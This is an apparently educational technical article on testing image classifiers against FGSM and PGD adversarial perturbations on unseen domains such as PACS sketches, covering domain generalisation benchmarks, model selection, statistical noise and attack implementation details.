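# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers in unseen domains, and whether MixUp and other augmentation help

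## What the test asks and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to labelled training images and then measure how often it labels new images correctly. The new images usually come from the same source as the training images and are unaltered. To test the classifier against adversarial attacks in an unseen domain, developers instead use images from a source that was not in the training data and alter them to cause wrong labels.

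A classifier is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven things: dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. It must then label sketches of the same seven things, after an attacker has changed the brightness of the sketches' pixels to cause wrong answers. The changes are too small for a person to notice. The test measures how many sketches the classifier still labels correctly. Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, using PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch), a set of 9,991 pictures that Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*.

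The classifier can fail here in two ways that have little to do with each other.

### Domain shift

A domain is a set of images with a shared origin or style, such as photographs, sketches or slides from one hospital. A source domain supplies labelled training images, and the target domain supplies the test images. The target domain is unseen if training used none of its images. Domain shift is a difference between the source and target image distributions when the classes are the same. For example, a sketch of a horse belongs to the same class as a photograph of one, but it lacks the colour, coat texture and background that a network trained on photographs may have relied on.

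Domain generalisation means training on several source domains in order to do well on an unseen target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without target data, a method must assume that something stays constant between the training and test domains, and methods differ in what they assume. Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier because the developer has unlabelled images from the target domain. Sketches are a natural unseen target. Li and colleagues chose them partly because they are scarce, so a developer often cannot collect enough of them to train on.

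The standard baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training: find the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. With source domains numbered i, each holding Nᵢ images x with labels y, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_k^i),\,y_k^i\big)$$

Here f is the network and ℓ is a loss that grows as the network gives the true label a lower probability. Dividing by Nᵢ keeps a large domain from outweighing a small one.

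In practice, ERM includes classic augmentation, which randomly edits single training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and, for one image in ten, conversion to grey. Hemati and colleagues object that each edit starts from one image in one domain and so cannot fully close the gap between domains. That seems right for most of these edits, although turning a photograph grey makes it slightly more like a sketch. MixUp at least uses more than one image, since it trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.

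The ERM objective includes only source images, so it doesn't constrain predictions on sketches when they are the unseen domain, and accuracy suffers even without an attack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 97.8% accuracy with photographs as the unseen domain and 79.1% with sketches.

### Adversarial examples

The objective also does not constrain how the network classifies images that are very close to a training image but not identical to it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that adding a barely perceptible perturbation to a correctly classified picture could change the network's answer. They called the perturbed pictures adversarial examples.

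The perturbation fools the network far more effectively than random noise does. In the same paper, the network still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made it mislabel every digit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation. If part of the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε × m × n. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the size Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use for PACS, has 150,528 values. Random noise pushes the sum up about as often as down, so most of the pushes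 cancel.

We don't yet know whether near-linearity is the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. They estimate that the set of images a standard network confidently assigns to a given class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, so almost any image is close to the set for almost any wrong class.

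Domain shift and adversarial attacks change images in nearly opposite ways. A sketch differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel, but the differences aren't designed to fool a classifier. An adversarial attack makes a very small change to an image, chosen to cause an error. Robustness to one is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other.

### What the attacker may do

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Two measures of the change are standard. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the overall change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels.

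Budgets in the two norms allow different changes to an image. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 3.04. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of that size could instead turn three pixels from black to white, which would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. A figure for accuracy under attack therefore means little without the norm and ε.

Both norms are proxies for whether a change is too small to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) says that the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, but adopts the ℓ∞ limit as a natural choice and leaves richer notions of similarity to later work.

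Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters, and can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM and PGD, the two attacks most central to this subject, are white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either queries the model and observes its outputs, or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. Such examples often transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of theirs also fooled networks trained from scratch on entirely different images. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence, and the white-box test is the sensible default even though it gives the attacker so much access. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of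 attacks that includes both kinds.

### Risk and accuracy on the target domain

The ordinary target risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels an image from the target domain. Write T for the distribution of target images and labels, and h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. Then

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\;\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$$

where the indicator **1** equals one for an error and zero otherwise. The robust target risk, in the form that Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, use, puts the attacker inside the average:

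$$R_T^{\mathrm{rob}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}$$

The subscript p is 2 or ∞, depending on the norm. For each target image, the maximum is over every altered image x′ within the budget, so the image counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one x′. The expectation is over T, so the attacker alters sketches. A classifier may resist small changes to its training photographs and still be easily fooled by small changes to sketches.

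Since the attacker may also leave the image as it is, robust risk can never be lower than ordinary risk. It splits into two parts:

$$R_T^{\mathrm{rob}}(h)=R_T(h)+\Pr_T\big[\,h(x)=y,\ \text{but some allowed } x' \text{ gets a wrong label}\,\big]$$

The first part is error that exists without any attack, and domain shift inflates it. The second is what the attacker adds.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked images, or one minus the ordinary risk. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the same images after a specified attack. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 sketches correctly and an attack causes it to mislabel 600 of those 800, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy is 20%. The share kept under attack is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, in this case 25%. A second classifier with 50% clean accuracy and 18% robust accuracy keeps a larger share, 36%, but labels fewer attacked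 sketches correctly. The share is therefore a poor guide to which classifier to prefer, though it helps show where the loss arises.

Measured robust accuracy can also be higher than one minus the robust risk. The formula uses the true worst case, but a real attack only searches for that case and can miss it, so a weak attack makes any classifier look robust. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the measured figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

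### Unseen attacks and out-of-distribution detection

The phrase "out-of-distribution robustness" also covers work on a different problem, defending against new attacks on familiar kinds of images. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treat each type of attack as a "domain". They train on some attacks and test on others, or on harsher settings of the same ones. The images come from the same two standard datasets throughout, so the experiments don't cover attacks on unseen image domains such as sketches.

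*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dataset shift from threat shift. Under dataset shift, a model faces an attack it met in training, applied to images with new characteristics, while under threat shift it faces a new attack on familiar images. The attacked-sketch test is about dataset shift. The distinction matters most for models trained on attacked images, since every attack is new to a model trained with plain ERM.

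Out-of-distribution detection differs even more from this test. A detector decides whether an input is unlike the training data, so the system can raise an alarm or decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls this a "related but distinct problem" from adversarial robustness. It also differs from domain generalisation, because a detector succeeds by flagging every sketch as unfamiliar, whereas a classifier in the attacked-sketch test has to label a sketched horse "horse". *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that out-of-distribution data can mean objects that were absent from training, or the same objects in a new style. Here it always means the same objects in a new style. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the target domain, and the text states whether it is measured with or without an attack.

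### Why a deployer needs both at once

Adversarial examples are still an unsolved problem. Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) call them a "persistent failure mode" and judge that neural networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision. A standard network in their study scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. A theoretical paper from February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reports the finding in its title. Convolutional networks are a standard design for image classifiers.

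Deployed software normally faces domain shift. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud et al., 2022) gives the example of a medical classifier trained on one hospital's images and then used at another. Its developer might know that it has good clean accuracy at the second hospital and good robust accuracy at the first, but neither result measures its accuracy on adversarially altered images at the second.

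The combined test becomes informative once a developer has made a model robust to attacks on familiar images and wants to know whether that robustness holds in unseen domains. It may add little for a network with ordinary training, which attacks already defeat on familiar images. On PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues found that such networks had under 2% robust accuracy even on the source domains. Among models already trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average when the images shifted.

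## Choosing the unseen domain and the models to compare

The combined test needs a dataset that covers the same classes in several domains. Hemati and colleagues and Alhamoud and colleagues both took theirs from DomainBed, a public test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their study. DomainBed includes the first five datasets in the table below. The last, Camelyon17, comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use.

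| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | Main difference between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | style |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clip art, product picture, real photo | style |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four photograph collections | selection habits of each collection |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | four wildlife camera sites | location |
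| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch | style |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 2 | five hospitals | tissue staining |

The Camelyon17 images are 96 × 96 pixel patches from slides of lymph-node tissue, and the classifier must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) attributes variation in the images mainly to differences in how hospitals stain their slides, and also to differences in acquisition protocol and patients.

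A good target domain is clearly different from the sources but still recognisable. Li and colleagues compared the average network features of source and target domains and found a much larger shift in PACS than in VLCS, whose domains are all photographs. A shift can also be too large for an attack test. In DomainBed, ERM correctly labels only 12.8% of DomainNet's quick drawings, so an attack can't lower its accuracy by much. ERM labels most PACS sketches correctly, so accuracy can fall far enough under attack to show differences between models.

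PACS is less convincing as a test of how models will perform in deployment. Koh and colleagues argue that shifts such as cartoons to photographs don't generally resemble the ones that deployed systems encounter, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few. PACS is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a claim about medical software should be tested on a dataset like Camelyon17.

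### Datasets with a single source

Many robustness studies train on one domain, usually ImageNet or CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes), and test on variants of it. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other synthetic corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 contain new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch, like PACS, changes the style of the images.

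Many attack-resistant models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already exist, so a developer can test dozens without training any. But with only one source domain, the training data contains no example of a change of domain, and MixUp between domains is impossible. The variants of these datasets also test very different things. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can resist corruptions and still fail on images from a different dataset, so robustness on CIFAR-10-C is weak evidence of robustness on sketches.

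Robust accuracies from different datasets aren't directly comparable, even at the same ε, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixel values to change. A Camelyon17 patch has nine times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, and a PACS image at its usual size has 49 times as many.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

Leave-one-domain-out testing uses each domain as the target once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing on PACS sketches. The developer then leaves out each of the other three domains in turn, training again from the same initial weights each time, and reports the four accuracies and their average.

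Testing on only one held-out domain can give a very misleading estimate of how much performance drops. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a network on three of the Camelyon17 hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on validation patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% at one of the two remaining hospitals and 67.3% at the other, drops of about 18 and 29 points.

The choice of target can also change which method looks better. DomainBed includes group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight during training to the source domains with the largest errors. On PACS, this method beat ERM by 2.0 points with cartoons as the target but lost by 7.0 points with sketches. Hemati and colleagues compared methods under attack with only sketches as the target, so their results don't establish whether their ranking would hold on paintings or cartoons.

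### Selecting a model without target images

Developers usually train many models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other hyperparameters (settings that aren't learned during training), then keep the best one. When the target domain is unseen, they have no target images for judging which model is best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for selecting a model.

**Source validation images.** The developer sets aside a fifth of the images from each source domain, pools them and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that a model that does well on the sources will also do well on the target.

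**A held-out source domain.** For each setting, the developer trains several models, leaving a different source domain out of each, and tests each model on the domain left out. The developer then chooses the setting with the best average result and retrains with it on all the source domains. This imitates the real task more closely, but each trial model learns from fewer domains than the final one.

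**Target images.** The developer keeps the model that does best on a validation set from the target domain. Researchers call this oracle selection.

With sketches as the target, ERM scored 79.1% under source validation, 73.5% under the held-out-domain rule and 80.4% under oracle selection. These gaps are large for this field, because no method beat ERM's average across the datasets by more than about a point under any rule Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. Two papers can therefore appear to reach different conclusions about a method only because they used different selection rules.

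Oracle selection leaks target information because it uses target labels to choose the model, even if no target image enters the training loss. This can greatly change a method's score, as it does on Colored MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Colour is a useful clue to the label in two of its domains and a misleading one in the third. With the third as the target, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every source domain, scored 10.1% under source validation and 65.2% under oracle selection. DomainBed limits the leak by allowing only 20 evaluations on the target validation set, one per hyperparameter setting, and by forbidding developers to use that set to decide when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still don't consider the result a valid benchmark.

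Target results can also leak in a less obvious way, because a developer may have used them earlier to narrow the range of settings to search, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They propose testing every trained model on several unseen domains, because a setting that happens to suit one is less likely to suit them all. On three domains of DomainNet, the gain from oracle selection fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points when one setting had to serve all three. On three domains of NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by surroundings, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10. PACS is poorly suited to this because holding out three of its domains would leave only one for training.

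Adversarial testing can also leak test information into model selection. A developer who keeps the model with the highest accuracy on attacked sketches has fitted the choice to both the sketch domain and the attack. Selecting on attacked source validation images avoids fitting the choice to sketches, though it may still be fitted to the attack.

### What must match across the models

A comparison shows the effect of a training method only if the models differ in little else, especially in architecture and pretraining. Most earlier work on PACS used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the 50-layer ResNet-50. Their plain ERM beat every published method on average, and they suspect that the larger network was part of the reason, along with strong augmentation and careful tuning. Pretraining matters even more. When Hemati and colleagues trained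 ResNet-18 on the same augmented PACS data, it averaged 87.0% accuracy on unseen domains starting from ImageNet weights and 66.1% starting from random weights.

The models being compared can differ in how many training images they have, which is easy to overlook. Hemati and colleagues propose Cross Domain Generative Augmentation (CDGA), which uses an image generator to redraw each source image in the style of every source domain. According to *Fuse and Attend* (2022), PACS has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. With sketches as the target, ERM therefore has 6,062 source images. CDGA adds three generated images for each, for a total of 24,248. Classic augmentation and MixUp also produce new training images, but only from the original 6,062.

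Generating more images can help whether or not they bridge domains. When Hemati and colleagues generated four times as many, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 73.9% for the network that started from random weights, but by only 1.4 points for the pretrained one. A useful control would be a model trained with the same number of generated images, each made within a single source domain, so that the models differ only in whether the new images bridge domains.

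Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. DomainBed tries 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and target domain, then repeats the whole study three times. Hemati and colleagues followed this for PACS. For DomainNet, they had generated more than four million images and could run their method only once, with default settings. Their DomainNet scores are marked "± 0.0" because there were no repeat runs, so that figure doesn't measure precision.

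Clean target accuracy is harder to match because it results from training, but the comparison still has to account for it. A model that starts five points ahead on clean sketches may stay ahead under a weak attack without being any more robust. The simplest remedy is to report clean and robust accuracy side by side. A developer can also compare training checkpoints with similar clean target accuracy, but choosing them requires target labels, so this method is suitable only for diagnosing a difference, not for selecting a model to deploy.

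Alhamoud and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They start every model from the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, select models using source-domain validation images, and average results over four random seeds.

### How a target becomes less unseen

Photographs are barely a meaningful test of an unseen domain for a network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, because it has already learnt a great deal about photographs like those in PACS. Yu and colleagues measured this with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to the source domains, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and so relies mostly on pretraining. With photographs as the target, linear probing scored 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, so adapting the whole network to paintings, cartoons and sketches added nothing. With sketches as the target, linear probing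 scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%, so sketches remain a meaningful test.

Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their class labels. With this pretraining, fine-tuning clearly beat linear probing on OfficeHome, which suggests that the result depended more on the source domains. But accuracy was lower, at 57.3% after fine-tuning with one such method, compared with 65.5% with ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

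Web-scale pretraining is a bigger problem. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, was trained on hundreds of millions of pairs collected online, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the training data of such models probably covers most existing test domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) provides the most direct evidence because it controlled the training data. When CLIP was trained only on natural images, or only on renditions such as drawings, its ability to generalise to the other kind dropped to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new domains therefore came from having trained on them.

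Having similar images in the pretraining data may not be enough for a model to classify a test image correctly. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found that a test image's visual similarity to its closest pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how closely CLIP matched the test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. Accuracy was close to perfect for well-matched images and could be almost zero for poorly matched ones. A close match nearly means that CLIP could already classify the image, so this result is not very surprising. Teterwak and colleagues also split the DomainBed test images by this score, and developers can use the poorly matched part as a fairer test of what a model learnt from the source domains.

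A text prompt can also give away the target domain. Hemati and colleagues test a variant called CDGA*, which gives the image generator a text description of that domain. For sketches, the prompt asks for a black-and-white sketch drawing with little detail. The description increased the number of generated images that were near-duplicates of real target images. The classifier trains on synthetic sketches but no real ones, so the domain is still unseen by the usual definition, even though the developer knew the target in advance. Ordinary CDGA omits the description, but its generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on web images that very likely included sketches. A fair report would list CDGA* separately and state what the generator's training data contained.

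### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the 3,929 PACS sketches correctly. If the sketches are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{3{,}929}}\approx 0.0064$$

or 0.64 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.25 points either way. The formula applies equally to robust accuracy, and a classifier with 20% robust accuracy has the same standard error.

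The sampling error reflects only which sketches happen to be in the dataset. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changes the result more. For ERM on sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a standard error of 0.9 points over three complete repeats, in which they redrew the hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. The standard deviation of individual results is √3 times that, about 1.56 points, which is more than twice the sampling error. Alhamoud and colleagues report a similar standard deviation, 1.72 points, for the clean target accuracy of their ordinary PACS models.

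If a developer trains one model with each of two methods, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of about 1.56 × √2, or 2.2 points, from training variation alone. A lead of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Averaging ten runs of each method would cut that standard deviation to 0.7 points. These figures are for clean accuracy and may differ under attack, so the developer should attack the model from every run.

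Sampling error matters less when both models are tested on the same sketches, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the first model is right on 200 sketches that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 120 that the first gets wrong, the first leads by 80 sketches, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of only 0.45 points. This shows that the first trained model beats the second on such sketches, but not that the method behind it would win again with a new seed.

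The formula also fails when images aren't independent. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the usual Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 patches from only 10 slides at one hospital. At 70% accuracy, the formula would give a standard error of 0.16 points. The true uncertainty is probably far larger, because patches from one slide share a patient and a stain. A developer should estimate it from the variation between slides.

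## Attacking the target images with FGSM and PGD

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss. During training, a developer uses the gradient to change the network's weights so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and changes the pixels so that the loss rises.

### Deriving FGSM

Write x for the pixel values of an image, y for its true label and g for the gradient of the loss L with respect to x. For a small change δ, a first-order expansion gives

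$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every δⱼ between −ε and ε. Each term depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can choose each δⱼ separately: +ε where gⱼ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

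The expansion predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the ℓ1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so moving one value less doesn't let another move more. A value with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient.

In a linear model the prediction is exact. Suppose the score for the correct class is s(x) = w·x + b. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight, and

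$$s(x')=s(x)-\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| = s(x)-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

If a two-class logistic model classifies an image with 150,528 values and every weight has size 0.001, an attack that uses the gradient signs with ε = 2/255 lowers the score by less than 0.00001 per value but by 1.18 in total. That is enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 70% to 42%. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the typical shift would be ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, or about 0.003. Using the gradient therefore makes the shift 388 times as large for the same ε, a factor equal to the square root of 150,528.

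Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under the attack with ε = 0.25.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the expansion may hold only very close to x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, although they should share one if the network were close to linear around the image. The networks were also significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That may be too strong, since the slope can change very little from one region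 to the next.

Experiments on ImageNet also give practical evidence that the linear prediction fails at larger budgets. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of roughly 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. If the loss kept rising linearly, a budget 16 times as large should raise the error rate much more.

### PGD step by step

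Projected gradient descent replaces the single large step with K small ones and recomputes the gradient before each. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. **Random start.** Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the original image x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. **Gradient step.** Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
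3. **Projection.** If a value now differs from its original by more than ε, move it back to the edge of the budget.
4. **Clipping.** Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until there have been K gradient steps.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where Π stands for the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)\Big)$$

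The projection measures distance from the original image x. If it measured distance from the previous step's image instead, the total change could grow to K × α, which can exceed the budget ε. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε.

PGD's steps must be small enough to follow the loss, but there must be enough of them to cross the allowed range. With a budget of ε and a step size of α, a pixel value needs 2ε/α steps to move from one end of the range to the other. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, so crossing the range takes eight steps. Their hardest test used 20 steps. An earlier version of the attack, which Kurakin and colleagues call the basic iterative method, starts from the clean image and moves one brightness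 level at a time. Their rule gives ten steps for a budget of 8.

The random start lets the attacker try again from a different place. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images, the runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find points with much higher losses. The images were handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about sketches.

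Iterating makes an attack much stronger against networks with ordinary training. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (Fronteau, Paran and Shabou, 2023) attacked two networks that sort scanned documents into 16 types, with clean accuracies of 90.8% and 89.0%. With ε = 0.02, about five brightness steps, FGSM reduced accuracy to 18.3% and 25.3%. Twenty iterations of the basic iterative method at the same ε reduced it to 0% and 0.3%. A developer who ran only FGSM might have concluded that the second network was somewhat robust.

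### An image with one pixel

A made-up image with a single pixel shows how FGSM can fail where PGD succeeds. Let ε be 4/255, and let u be the change in the pixel as a fraction of that budget, so that u = 0.25 makes it one brightness step lighter and u = 1 makes it four steps lighter. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The classifier is right while m is positive. Suppose that

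$$m(u)=1.2\,(u-0.5)^2-0.1$$

At u = 0 the margin is 0.2 and its slope is −1.2, so making the pixel lighter lowers the margin and raises the loss. If the slope stayed constant, the margin would be −1.0 at u = 1, a clear misclassification. FGSM therefore jumps to u = 1. But the margin follows a curve that reaches its lowest point at u = 0.5 and climbs back to 0.2 at u = 1, so the attack fails.

PGD with steps of 0.25, starting from the clean image to keep the arithmetic simple, succeeds after one step.

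| Attack | u | Margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.200 | right |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.200 | right |
| PGD, one step | 0.25 | −0.025 | wrong |
| PGD, two steps | 0.50 | −0.100 | wrong |

After two steps the slope is zero and PGD stops moving. With a random start, PGD could begin anywhere between u = −1 and u = 1 and would need at most five steps to cause an error.

The classifier is wrong whenever u lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. FGSM with half the budget would land at u = 0.5 and succeed. A larger FGSM budget can therefore give a higher measured accuracy, even though it allows every change the smaller one does.

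The step size matters for PGD too. With steps of 1 from the clean image, PGD would jump to u = 1, where the slope is reversed, then jump back to 0 and repeat this forever. With steps of 0.6, it would alternate between u = 0.6, where the classifier is wrong, and u = 0, where it is right. An attack that checked only the last image would succeed or fail depending on whether K was odd or even. A developer should count the attack as successful if the classifier mislabels any image along the way, since they are all within the budget.

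### True labels and images already misclassified

Both attacks use the true label y. The developer already needs the target labels to score the test, and the domain remains unseen if the attacks use them too, as long as the results don't influence which model the developer keeps. Using the true label is also realistic, because someone who tampers with a picture of a horse normally knows that it shows a horse.

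The alternative is to use the label that the model predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommend this for one-step attacks because of what they call label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, apparently because FGSM with the true label adds a simple pattern that reveals the label. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, so PGD can use the true label without it. Label leaking also shouldn't affect a model that never trained on attacked images.

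The choice between true and predicted labels matters more in an unseen domain, because the two differ only when the model is wrong, and it is wrong more often there. The ordinary PACS models that Alhamoud and colleagues trained mislabelled about 5% of source images and 20% of target images. On TerraIncognita, the wildlife camera dataset, the error rate on target images was 56%. An attack that uses the predicted label pushes mislabelled images away from a wrong answer and may push some into the right one.

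Researchers also disagree about whether to attack images that the model already gets wrong. Alhamoud and colleagues define an attack only for correctly classified images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, note that this requirement is common but varies between papers. For robust accuracy there is no need to attack the others, since they count as errors anyway. If the developer attacks them anyway, a step that overshoots may correct a few by accident. The safe formula counts an image only if the model labels it correctly both before and after the attack:

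$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_k)=y_k \text{ and } h(x'_k)=y_k\}$$

Fronteau and colleagues report accuracy over all attacked images. They also define the attack success rate as the fraction of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. If robust accuracy is counted as above, this rate equals one minus the share of clean accuracy kept under attack.

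Like that share, the success rate can mislead when models differ in clean accuracy. A model that recognises only the clearest sketches is attacked only on those, so it may look more resistant than a model that also recognises difficult ones. To compare resistance alone, a developer can attack only the sketches that both models label correctly.

### Pixel scale, cropping and batch normalisation

Networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive normalised images. For each colour channel, the software subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.23 on a 0 to 1 scale. If a developer mistakenly adds 2/255 to the normalised values, the original pixel values change by only 0.23 × 2/255. That is less than half a brightness step, so rounding would remove the attack when the result is saved as an 8-bit image.

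The simplest protection is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network. The attack then works on pixels between 0 and 1, and the budget, projection and clipping all use that scale. Attack software may also leave out the clipping. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as optional for FGSM, so the developer has to check that it is on.

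Published budgets are hard to compare because papers use different pixel scales and don't always state them. Kurakin and colleagues give ε in brightness steps from 0 to 255. A well-known ImageNet example in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues uses ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness step because of the range their network converts pixels to. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same ε would be 1.8 steps. Hemati and colleagues describe their attacks on PACS sketches by the FGSM size ρ and the number of PGD iterations K. They don't state the pixel scale of ρ or a budget or step size for PGD in that description, so a reader can't tell how large the changes were.

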